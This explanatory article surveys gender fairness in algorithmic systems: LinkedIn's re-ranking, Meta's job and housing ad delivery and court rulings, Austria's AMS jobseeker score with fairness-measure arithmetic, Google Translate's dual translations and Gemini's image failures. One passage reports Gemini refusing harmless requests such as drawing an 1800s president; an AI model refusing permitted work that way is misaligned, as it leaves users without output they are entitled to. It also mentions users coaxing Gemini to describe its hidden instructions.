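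The first figure exaggerates the original problem, because the rule is so strict that even lists drawn without regard to gender would usually break it. In a large pool with 40% women, only about 8% of randomly drawn top-ten lists would comply.

A second, more informative measure is the logarithm of the ratio of actual share to target share for the gender furthest below its target in the top 100. The average was −0.259 for the original lists, so this gender had about 77% of its target share. Re-ranking brought the average to −0.011, or 99%. Chance alone would give about −0.08 in a pool with 40% women, so the skew in the original lists was probably real. The measure doesn't show how often women were the disadvantaged gender.

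The number of messages that recruiters sent to candidates did not change significantly with the new lists, and neither did the number that candidates answered favourably. LinkedIn then extended the rule to all Recruiter users worldwide. These business metrics count messages to all candidates, so they don't show whether recruiters contacted or hired more women.

### A target taken from the present pool

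Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches the search as qualified, and on that assumption the rule roughly achieves equal opportunity. But the recruiter chooses the search criteria, which determine the target for women. Suppose 1,000 people have the right skills and 400 of them are women. The recruiter adds a filter for five years as a manager, which leaves 300 people, including 60 women. The target drops from 40% to 20%, and the top ten now needs two women instead of four. If employers have long promoted men more readily, the lower target reflects that bias, even though every list complies with the rule.

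The rule also leaves the order among the women unchanged, so if the model gives higher scores to candidates who resemble past male hires, the women who resemble those men most still rank above the other women.

LinkedIn's algorithm accepts any target, so the company could have set a higher one. It chose women's share of the candidate pool partly because recruiters can easily understand it. If a third of the sales associates in a city are women, about a third of the people in the results will be women. A higher target would need a justification from outside the data, and a rule that openly uses gender may also raise legal problems.

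### Whether employers then choose more women

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how people choose workers from a re-ranked list. They took three sets of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs. Each set had seven men and three women, with most of the women near the bottom of TaskRabbit's ranking. They recruited 1,079 people online to act as employers and choose four workers, in order of preference, for each of three jobs. Participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, a random order or an order based on LinkedIn's algorithm.

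| Job | Women among first choices: TaskRabbit's order | Re-ranked | Women among all four choices: TaskRabbit's order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking had a large effect on who came first and a small one on who was among the four. For moving assistance, the 5.2-point increase amounts to about one more woman for every five employers. Which effect matters more depends on whether the employer has one job to fill or several. Random order alone raised women's share of first choices for moving assistance from 10.3% to 22.0%, so much of their disadvantage came from their low positions in the ranking.

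The effect of re-ranking also depended on the other information employers saw, such as the number of jobs each worker had completed. In one set of candidates, the women's records resembled the men's, and re-ranking raised the women's share of employers' four choices for moving jobs from 11.9% to 21.6%. In another, the women had completed far fewer jobs, and their share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In the third, the women had such good reviews that employers already chose them often, and re-ranking changed little.

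Some employers also had a gender preference that the order of candidates did not remove. When the lists showed workers' real genders, participants were less likely to choose women for moving jobs than for event staffing, after accounting for the workers' records and positions in the list. When the researchers swapped the genders, making men the minority, the men did best in moving jobs. In a sample of 100 detailed explanations, about one in eight participants wrote that they had deliberately balanced men and women. A few favoured one gender for one job and compensated in another.

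The experiment probably overestimates the effect of LinkedIn's rule. The researchers looked for lists in which women ranked low, and their re-ranking put the women second, fourth and sixth. With the stated target of 42% women, LinkedIn's algorithm would have put them third, fifth and eighth. Nobody was actually hired, and the participants had little at stake because the researchers told them they would get a 15-cent bonus if the company hired anyone they recommended.

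### Who sees a job advert

Many people learn of jobs from adverts instead of a recruiter's message. On Facebook an advertiser can address an advert to everyone in a city, but Meta, which owns Facebook, decides which of them see it. Each time a user has a free advertising slot, Meta holds an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

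total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a machine learning model's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a garage bids $5 per click to advertise a mechanic's job. The model gives a man a 2% chance of clicking and a woman 1%, so, leaving quality aside, the advert is worth 10 cents for him and 5 cents for her. If the best competing advert is worth 7 cents for both, he sees the job and she doesn't. If every man and woman had these estimates, only men would see the advert because of a difference of one percentage point in predicted clicks. Women who never see the advert can't click on it, so the next round of data contains no evidence against the prediction.

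The campaign group Global Witness tested this with real job adverts from the site Indeed. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, describes the test in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı. Global Witness gave the adverts gender-neutral pictures and wording and paid Facebook to run them. After about a week, Facebook had shown the adverts for electricians and mechanics mainly to men and those for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women. The American television station KVIA reported similar results from six countries, including India and South Africa.

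Differences in the price of reaching men and women, as well as in predicted clicks, may skew who sees an advert. In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran a gender-neutral advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. More men than women saw it, although women who saw it were more likely to click than men. They attribute the gap to other advertisers paying more to reach young women, so an algorithm that buys the most views for a given budget shows the advert to more men. In the garage example, even if both users had the same 2% chance of clicking, a cosmetics advert worth 12 cents would outbid the job advert for the woman's view.

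Price can't be the whole explanation. If women are more expensive to reach, every advert for the same audience should lean towards men, but the adverts for teachers leaned towards women. Earlier audits cited by Imana and colleagues ran pairs of different adverts at the same time and for the same audience, so that both faced the same competition, and still found skews by gender. Prices and predictions probably both contribute, in proportions that vary between adverts. A rule about who sees an advert can apply whatever the cause, because a woman who isn't shown the advert misses the job either way.

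### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta built such a rule because of a lawsuit over housing. In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in its delivery of housing adverts, and a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum, according to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* It also agreed to develop what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The settlement covers only housing, but Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that Meta volunteered to apply the system to adverts for jobs and credit too.

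The system compares two ratios based on impressions, the number of times users see an advert. The eligible ratio is women's share of the impressions of all adverts shown in the last 30 days to everyone the advertiser wanted to reach. The delivery ratio is women's share of the impressions of this advert. With two genders, the "variance" in the system's name is the difference between these ratios. If women account for 50% of the eligible impressions and 10% of the advert's impressions, the variance is 40 percentage points.

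Meta has to keep this gap small for most housing adverts, though not for all of them. These are the shares that must stay within each limit:

| Largest permitted gap | Adverts with 300 or more impressions | Adverts with 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10 points | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, 5 points | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10 points | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5 points | 56.8% | 61.0% |

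The system measures the gap repeatedly while an advert runs and corrects it by multiplying the advertiser's bid. With a multiplier of 1.5, the garage's advert would be worth 7.5 cents for the woman instead of 5, and would beat the competitor's at 7. The system can also lower bids for the group that has seen too much of the advert.

The component that decides whether to raise or lower a bid doesn't receive the user's gender. It receives the latest gap and a numerical summary of the user, and has learned from these which adjustments tend to close gaps. It can work only if the summary contains proxies for gender, which are also why deleting gender from the data fails as a remedy.

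Unlike LinkedIn's rule, Meta's target doesn't depend on who is qualified for a job or wants it, so it is closer to equal selection rates. It also counts impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that an advert has a gap of zero if 100 men see it once each and one woman sees it 100 times.

Meta can also choose which adverts miss the targets. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions, so Meta could meet the 81% target for race by correcting only the smaller adverts, leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues present this as a loophole but have no evidence that Meta uses it.

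### Compliance and side effects

Meta had to reach the 10-point targets for larger adverts by the end of 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta pays and the department approved, issued five verification reports between June 2023 and October 2024. Guidehouse only recalculates the gaps from totals that Meta supplies, and it runs no adverts of its own.

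In what they describe as the first independent test, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical adverts for products and services such as golf, a hair product, university courses and insurance, with a budget of $20 each. They declared one advert in each pair as a housing advert, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the gap was above 10 points without the system and below 10 with it. There was little gender gap to correct, because it was already under 5 points in 15 of 18 pairs.

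The researchers couldn't see Meta's target, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery of the corrected adverts. This makes those adverts look close to the target almost by definition. But very different adverts reached similar audiences, which suggests that the correction works.

Corrected adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more to reach 1,000 people. In all three gender comparisons for the hair product, fewer women and fewer men saw the corrected advert. An employer with a fixed budget would therefore reach fewer people with a corrected job advert.

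The researchers avoided this by splitting the $20 equally between Black women, Black men, White women and White men and running a separate campaign for each. This simpler method generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Most advertisers don't know their audience's gender and race well enough to do this, but Meta could do it for them.

There is less evidence on job adverts, and it is less encouraging. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair advert as a job advert, 55% to 60% of its impressions went to Black users, compared with 43% to 44% when declared as housing and 60% to 65% with no declaration. Meta's voluntary correction for jobs seems much weaker than the compulsory one for housing. The test used a single advert, repeated three times, and measured race, so the effect on women's chances of seeing a real vacancy remains unknown.

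### The Dutch and French decisions

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a European equality body, found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's adverts in Europe, had discriminated indirectly by gender in showing vacancies to Dutch users. Indirect discrimination means that a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, which brought the case, did not have to show how the algorithm worked. Their adverts were shown unevenly to men and women, and Meta failed to demonstrate that its algorithm did not discriminate. Dotto (2025) reported for CNN, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, that the Institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

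Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, the company acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used gender, along with age, interests and location. The complainants had also found differences by age, but the Institute did not consider those discriminatory.

France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion about gender on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two French women's groups. It gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling in November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

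The French deadline passed in January 2026. In the October 2026 interview, Bannor called the Dutch decision a precedent but did not describe any change Meta had made to its algorithm in response. In the United States, court oversight of the housing system was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, no court now supervises Meta's targets for housing adverts. Meta's system for job adverts never had targets that a court could enforce.

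## Austria's jobseeker model and the conflict between fairness measures

Unlike Amazon's engineers, who tried to remove gender from a score, the research firm Synthesis Forschung deliberately included it in the model it built for Austria's public employment service, the AMS. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes how the model estimated an unemployed person's chance of finding work from their gender, age, citizenship, education, health, care duties, occupation, employment history and region.

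### The score and the three groups

The model forecast a jobseeker's chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and at least 180 days in the next two years. These forecasts determined which of three groups the jobseeker belonged to. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter and colleagues, 2020) and the trade news site PPC Land describe the support the AMS planned for each group. The last two columns cover people with complete employment records at the start of their unemployment.

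| Group | Rule | Planned support | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term chance above 66% | Less | 39% | 21% |
| Middle | Everyone else | Most | 58% | 74% |
| Low | Long-term chance below 25% | Less, and no expensive specialised training | 3% | 5% |

The AMS expected people in the high group to find work anyway. It also said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the chances of either the high or the low group.

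Both forecasts came from logistic regression, which adds up coefficients for a person's characteristics and converts the sum into a probability. The documentation gives the coefficients of one short-term model. The sum starts at 0.10 for an Austrian man under 30 with only compulsory schooling, a service job, good health, four years of steady work and a home in a favourable region. Being a woman lowers it by 0.14, and care duties lower it by another 0.15, but only for women. The AMS defended this by saying care duties had hardly affected men's chances in its data. Some other deductions are much larger, such as 0.70 for people aged 50 or over and 0.67 for a health impairment.

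These are the resulting chances for three people who are otherwise identical, with and without a short spell of unemployment in one of the previous four years:

| | No earlier spell | One earlier spell |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 52% | 68% |
| Woman | 49% | 65% |
| Woman with care duties | 45% | 61% |

An earlier spell raises the chance, perhaps because many people with one are seasonal workers who soon return to a job. Of the six people in the table, only the man with an earlier spell is in the high group.

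### The ban and the court cases

The AMS began testing the system in late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from that date unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority also considered the scores to be automated decisions, which EU data protection law generally forbids if they significantly affect a person and no human is meaningfully involved. The AMS replied that its advisers made the final decision, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban.

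Three years later, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that judgment in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). The court applied a new EU ruling on credit scores, under which calculating a score can be an automated decision if the score largely determines what somebody else decides. The lower court had not established how much the advisers would rely on the model, so it had to hear the case again.

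On 1 September 2025 the lower court ruled for the AMS a second time. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers had to interview each jobseeker before assessing them and that the software could not overwrite the advisers' corrections. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal.

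The AMS's court victory has little practical effect. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, doesn't plan to revive it. The case was about data protection, so the courts did not decide whether lowering women's scores was discriminatory. *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019) had called the model "very likely illegal" under anti-discrimination law.

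### Whether the lower score hurt women

The AMS said that the coefficients captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market, and that realistic forecasts would help it spend limited money well. This argument is fairly strong at the border between the high and middle groups. The man with a 68% chance would have received less support, while the otherwise identical woman with 65% would have stayed in the middle group, which received the most. If Synthesis had left gender out of the model and nothing else had changed, both would have scored roughly 67%, and the woman would have lost support because the model overestimated her chances.

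Critics said that the model turned discrimination by employers into a reason to give women less support. This would have happened at the border of the low group. If employers' prejudice lowered a woman's long-term chance of employment from 26% to 24%, she would move into that group and lose access to expensive training. PPC Land reports that the low group kept access to 90–95% of support measures, but the excluded courses may be those that most improve a person's prospects.

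Only 5% of the women in the first table are in the low group, but the table leaves out many of the people most at risk. Synthesis used separate models for people with gaps in their records, including those returning to work after a long absence. In Vienna, 29% of people with such records were in the low group from the start. Even among people with complete records, 45% of those still unemployed after a year were in the low group, as were 65% of those still unemployed after two. The documentation doesn't break these figures down by gender or give the gender coefficient for the long-term forecast, so the size of the effect on women is unknown.

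Allhutter and colleagues also warn that the forecasts could be self-fulfilling. If people in the low group get less training and therefore find fewer jobs, their records will lower the scores of similar people when the AMS updates the model. The AMS first cited a policy of equal funding for men and women as a safeguard, but that policy had ended by 2020.

As a further safeguard, advisers could overrule the score. According to the AMS, the advisers' own assessments were usually more pessimistic than the model's, so the model might have kept some people out of the low group. But Allhutter and colleagues cite research on a similar system in Poland, where staff hardly ever changed the suggested group.

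The critics' best argument is against the funding rule rather than the gender coefficient, because the AMS could have used the same scores to give the low group the most support. Removing gender from the model would have left the rule in place, along with every other characteristic that lowers women's scores, such as an employment history interrupted by childcare.

### Why the measures conflict

Holl and colleagues report that 80% of the men and 80% of the women in the high group found at least 90 days of work within the set period. This figure is the group's precision, the share of selected people who have the predicted outcome. By that measure the model treated women and men equally, although it put 39% of men and only 21% of women in the high group.

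Two other measures are error rates. The miss rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to select, and equal opportunity requires it to be the same for men and women. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model selects. In 2016, during a dispute over software that predicts reoffending in the United States, Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the values of these measures constrain one another.

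Let p be a group's base rate, v the precision and m the miss rate. The model correctly selects a share p(1 − m) of the whole group. These people make up a fraction v of everyone it selects, so the people it selects wrongly are a share p(1 − m)(1 − v)/v of the group. Dividing by the share without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If a model has the same precision and miss rate for men and women but the base rates differ, its false-positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are when everyone the model selects has the outcome or when no one it selects does.

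For example, suppose that 50% of men and 40% of women find work, and that for both the precision is 80% and the miss rate is 20%. With 1,000 people of each gender, this gives:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Find work | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly selected | 400 | 320 |
| Wrongly selected | 100 | 80 |
| Don't find work | 500 | 600 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 13.3% |

An engineer who wants equal false-positive rates has to give up something else. Raising the women's rate to 20% while keeping their precision at 80% is impossible, because the model would have to select 120% of the women who get jobs. Lowering the men's rate to 13.3% is possible, but their miss rate would rise to 47%. The engineer could also let the model wrongly select 40 more women, but precision for women would fall to 73%, and a woman in the high group would then be less likely to find work than a man in it.

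Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, also in 2016, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They asked for calibration, for the same average score among men and women who have the outcome, and for the same average score among those who don't. Call these two averages a and b. A calibrated score must average out to the group's base rate, so

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, and therefore b/(1 − a) = p/(1 − p)

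If a and b are the same for both groups, the left side of the second equation is too, so the base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect (a is 1 and b is 0). For example, if people who find work have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, those who don't must average 0.3 in the group with a base rate of 50% and 0.2 in the group with a base rate of 40%.

The AMS published only precision, which does not measure misses, but the figures allow a rough inference. With a precision of 80%, the model correctly placed about 31% of all men and 17% of all women in the high group. If the miss rates were equal, men must have found work nearly twice as often as women. If the gap in finding work was smaller, the model missed a larger share of the women who would soon have had a job than of the men. With invented job-finding rates of 55% for men and 45% for women, the miss rates would be 43% for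 men and 63% for women, and the false-positive rates 17% and 8%.

For a lender or an employer, those miss rates would put women at an unfair disadvantage. At the AMS, a miss meant that somebody who would have found work anyway received extra support. A false positive was worse for the jobseeker, who struggled to find work and got less help, and in this example it happens more often to men. Since the measures can't all be equal, the choice between them should depend on which error does the most harm in each use.

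### What a constraint costs

If the estimated chances are right and the model uses a cut-off of 50%, an output constraint that changes any of its decisions can't improve its expected accuracy. If the model stops selecting someone with a 55% chance, its prediction for that person has a 45% chance of being right instead of 55%. In general, reversing the decision on someone with chance q lowers the expected number of correct predictions by |2q − 1|.

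In the example above, the model selects 500 men and 400 women, and its predictions are correct for 82% of the 2,000 people. Equal selection rates could mean selecting 450 of each. If the 50 men removed have chances of 55% and the 50 women added have chances of 45%, the model makes ten fewer correct predictions, and accuracy falls to 81.5%. If their chances are 70% and 30%, it falls to 80%. The first few changes near the cut-off therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, and each further change reduces it more.

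Better prediction doesn't prevent this loss of accuracy. By Kamiran and Calders' formula, even a perfect model, which selects exactly the 500 men and 400 women who find work, would lose at least five points. Equal opportunity wouldn't reduce the perfect model's accuracy, because the model already selects everyone who finds work. This is a good reason to prefer equal opportunity when the labels are reliable.

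### When accuracy is a poor yardstick

People often reply that the lost accuracy is only lost agreement with a biased record. In the invented hiring committee's records, ignoring gender lowered agreement with the committee but led to more correct decisions about who could do the job.

The reply is right only under certain conditions. With the same numbers, suppose that 500 men and 500 women are suitable for a job, but prejudiced managers recorded 100 of the suitable women as unsuitable. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly selects 500 men and 400 women and misses 100 suitable women. A constraint requiring equal selection rates makes it select 100 more women. If they are the women whom the managers mislabelled, every decision is correct. But if the model picks them at random from the remaining 600 women, only about 17 will be suitable, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 100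 to about 166. The constraint increases true accuracy only if more than half of the added women are suitable.

If the managers' labels were correct and only 400 women were suitable, all 100 additions would be mistakes. The records look identical in both cases, so no one can tell from them whether the reply applies.

The AMS's label was the number of days a person worked, which is a recorded fact even when employers discriminate. It was therefore a reasonable measure for predicting who would struggle to find a job, and the reply fails for that purpose. Raising women's scores to match men's would have made the forecasts less accurate and moved some women out of the middle group.

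But the AMS also wanted to use the scores to decide who should get training, and for that it needed to know how much training would improve each person's chances. A course that raises a woman's chance of work from 20% to 35% does more good than one that raises a man's from 55% to 60%, although she has the lower score. The published coefficients can't measure such effects. Having taken a training course lowers the score by 0.21, most likely because the AMS had sent people to courses when they were already having trouble finding work. To find out whether expensive training was wasted on the low group, the AMS would have had to give it to some of them, ideally chosen at random, and compare their later employment with the rest of the group's.

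## Google's rules for translations and generated images

The Turkish sentence "O bir doktor" can mean either "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor", because "o" means both "he" and "she". A translation program has no later outcome to check its choice against, whereas the AMS could compare its forecasts with what happened to jobseekers. Google Translate used to give "He is a doctor", and "She is a nurse" for the equivalent sentence about a nurse. Kuczmarski (2018) explains in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that the program learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples on the web and gave only one translation even where two were possible. When a program must give a single answer, a moderate majority of male doctors in the examples can lead it to choose "he" every time, as with the labels for pictures of cooks.

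Google later adopted an explicit rule for such translations, and the rule is still in use. It also tuned its Gemini chatbot to vary the people in generated pictures, but the pictures caused such an outcry that Google withdrew the feature within three weeks.

### Two translations instead of one

In December 2018 Translate began to show both a feminine and a masculine version of some translations. The change covered single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes three steps for the Turkish sentences:

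1. A classifier decides whether the text leaves a person's gender open. A list of pronouns isn't enough, because "Biliyor mu?" contains no pronoun and can mean either "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google trained the classifier on thousands of examples rated by people, and estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries are ambiguous.
2. For an ambiguous query, the translation model produces a feminine, a masculine and a default version. It learned to do this from examples that engineers had sorted by gender and marked accordingly. It produces the requested gender 99% of the time.
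3. The program checks that the two gendered versions differ only in gender. If one has "really" where the other has "actually", it shows the default translation alone.

The last step was so strict that Translate showed both versions for only about 60% of the queries that qualified. The rest got a single translation, as before.

*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a method that avoids most of these failures. Translate first produces one ordinary translation. If the source sentence is gender-neutral but the translation is gendered, a second model rewrites the translation for the other gender, and the program again checks that nothing else has changed. Google no longer needs a separate ambiguity detector for each source language.

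To train the rewriting model, Google swapped the pronouns in a large collection of English sentences. Some swaps have two possible results, since "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her car". A language model chose the more natural sentence.

Google defines bias as choosing a gender when the source text leaves it open. The new method reduced bias by 95% for Turkish, compared with 60% for the old method, and by at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. When Translate showed two versions, both were needed 97% of the time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Turkish queries are ambiguous and the original system chose a gender in all 100. The new method would choose a gender in about 5 of them, and would show an unnecessary pair for about 3 of the other 900 queries.

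This definition doesn't require a target for the share of women, so Google never had to decide how many doctors should be women. A program that alternated between "he" and "she" would mention men and women equally often, but by Google's measure it would be biased in every ambiguous sentence.

According to Google's help page, the feature now covers single words in several languages, and short phrases and sentences in fewer. The feminine version comes first in English because the labels are in alphabetical order.

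AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* describes a different problem, which the rule doesn't solve. Translate goes through English for pairs of languages with few translated examples. A feminine word for "nurse" becomes the neutral English word, and the program then has to choose a gender in the final language. The original sentence specified the gender, so only one answer is correct, and offering two would be worse than keeping that information.

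### Gemini's pictures of the past

Google added image generation to Gemini at the start of February 2024. Users soon posted pictures of a woman pope, a Black Founding Father and racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. The Verge, as quoted on downes.ca, reported that a request for a US senator from the 1800s produced what looked like women of colour. The first woman senator took office in 1922, so such pictures misrepresent the Senate of the 1800s as a body that included women.

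On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. The Verge found that it would not draw an American president from the 1800s, though Google may have added that refusal as a hasty fix for the first failure.

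Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. The usual explanation is that Gemini added terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to a user's request before passing it to the image model. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) bases this explanation partly on a user's claim to have persuaded Gemini to describe its instructions. In Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, the AI expert Peter Gostev reports a similar result from his own prompt. Chatbots can invent details about their own instructions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

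Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told the Washington Post that Google might have added such terms or prioritized pictures of people with darker skin. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions, according to the Post report republished in the Anchorage Daily News (2024).

Google had a real problem to correct. Android Authority relays a former employee's account that, before the launch, testers found that the unfiltered model tended to show dark-skinned people for the prompt "rapist", and asked for more time. Meta overcorrected too. Its image generator drew criticism for showing racially diverse Founding Fathers, according to the research institute Brookings.

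### Why the translation rule worked better

People who know Turkish can tell from a sentence alone whether it specifies a person's gender, so Google could collect their answers, train a model on them and measure the model's errors. But whether a request for a picture leaves gender open also depends on facts about the world that the request may not mention.

OpenAI's rule for its DALL-E image generator, announced in 2022, applied to any prompt, such as "firefighter", that described a person without specifying race or gender. That condition is easy to check, but a prompt for "a US senator from the 1800s" also meets it, even though all US senators in that century were men.

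Translate also leaves the choice to the user. The steps Johnson describes should turn the Turkish for "He/she was US president in 1850" into both "He was US president in 1850" and "She was US president in 1850". The second is a faithful translation but false, and a user who sees both can reject it. Gemini showed users only the finished picture, with no sign that the software had chosen the person's gender.

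The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini. Correcting a translated sentence often means changing only a pronoun, while generating a picture also involves choosing a person's age, skin colour and clothes. Google also published no error rate for Gemini, and users naturally shared the worst pictures.

### Presidents in 1850 and in the future

A good diversity rule would treat "a US president in 1850" and "a future US president" differently. Both people who held the office in 1850, Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore, were men, so the first prompt calls for a man. The gender of a future president is unknown, but a generator without a diversity rule might well draw only men, because its training pictures of presidents show men. A rule that varies gender would be useful for the second prompt.

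Neither prompt contains a gender word, so a rule like OpenAI's would vary gender in both, which would be wrong for one of them. Without a rule, the generator would probably draw men in both, which would also be wrong for one.

| Prompt | What settles the gender | Suitable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A US president in 1850 | The historical record | Men |
| The next pope | The Church's rules | Men |
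| A US president | What the user has in mind | Women and men, for the user to choose |
| A future US president | Nothing yet | Women and men |

Prompts that give no date are the hardest. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 60 prompts that classes both "pope" and "president of the united states" as male, the first because only men can become pope and the second because no woman has been president. The Church's rule also applies to the next pope, but the next president could be a woman. Tuning a generator to score well on this test would teach it never to draw a woman as president, even for a novel set in 2060.

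In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) separate questions about how the world is from questions about how it should be. When a request doesn't specify which the user wants, they recommend leaving the decision to people, and give Translate's two versions as an example.

Historical accuracy can also require showing women. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) includes a prompt about a historical group of programmers who were all women. An unmodified generator drew far too many men, and a method that equalised the genders still made half of the programmers men. Turning off every diversity rule therefore doesn't guarantee historically accurate images.

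For many prompts about the past, nobody has exact figures for the real mix of people. *Synthetic History* (2025) compares generated pictures with a language model's estimates of who did various activities in different periods, because the categories were too broad for a reliable historical baseline. Those estimates may contain the same stereotypes as the pictures.

### Checking the facts before varying gender

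Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much a general diversity instruction reduces accuracy. They asked image generators to show participants in historical events, with 156 test cases on gender. They scored each picture on whether it was right to include or leave out women, and did the same for men. A picture that adds a woman to an all-male group is right about men but wrong about women, so it scores 50%.

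These are the results for DALL-E 3, with an instruction that people of any gender can have the role:

| Request | Score |
|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 78.4% |
| Diversity instruction | 69.7% |
| The same, after a language model reasons step by step | 71.8% |
| The same, after a language model reads relevant Wikipedia passages | 79.3% |

Reasoning alone did little to restore accuracy. Even when the language model correctly inferred that only men had taken part, the diversity instruction could lead it to include women in the planned picture. Adding retrieved facts brought accuracy back to about its original level.

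Friedrich and colleagues tried a similar check on Stable Diffusion 3.5. When they varied gender and race at random, the generator also changed people whose gender or race the prompt had fixed. They then used a language model to identify which characteristics each prompt left open, by majority vote over several answers, and to add suitable terms to the prompt. This improved variety without the extra mistakes, but the test was small, and the researchers used another AI model to classify the people in the pictures.

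Checking first also seems to help with written answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had ten language models decide, before answering a question, whether a difference between groups should matter. This method was the best at recognizing cases that call for different treatment in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But giving a model the correct answer to the first step did not always improve its final decision. The questions were about values, such as whether to increase a group's share of an occupation, so the results may not apply to historical pictures.

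Ars Technica reported in 2024 that OpenAI had refined its instructions to keep variety in generated images while mostly avoiding historical errors. Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana)*, the documentation for a later model, describes a "Thinking" process that refines the composition before drawing, and the ability to look up facts in Google Search. Both could help the model depict a president in 1850 accurately, but the documentation doesn't present them as a response to the 2024 failure. Neither feature determines which gender to show when a prompt doesn't specify one, and generated pictures of many occupations still show too few women.

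### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which made the pictures an official argument against diversity rules. One of its examples is a major AI model that showed Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope with the wrong race or sex. The order doesn't name Google, but the description matches Gemini.

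According to the order, the model did this because it was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy", where DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. Raghavan's explanation for Google was that its attempt to show a range of people had failed to allow for exceptions. He did not describe a decision to rank diversity above accuracy.

The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful and prioritize historical accuracy. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue guidance, which had to let suppliers meet the disclosure part of the second principle by publishing documents such as a model's standing instructions.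 If an agency ends a contract because a supplier broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the supplier pays for shutting the model down.

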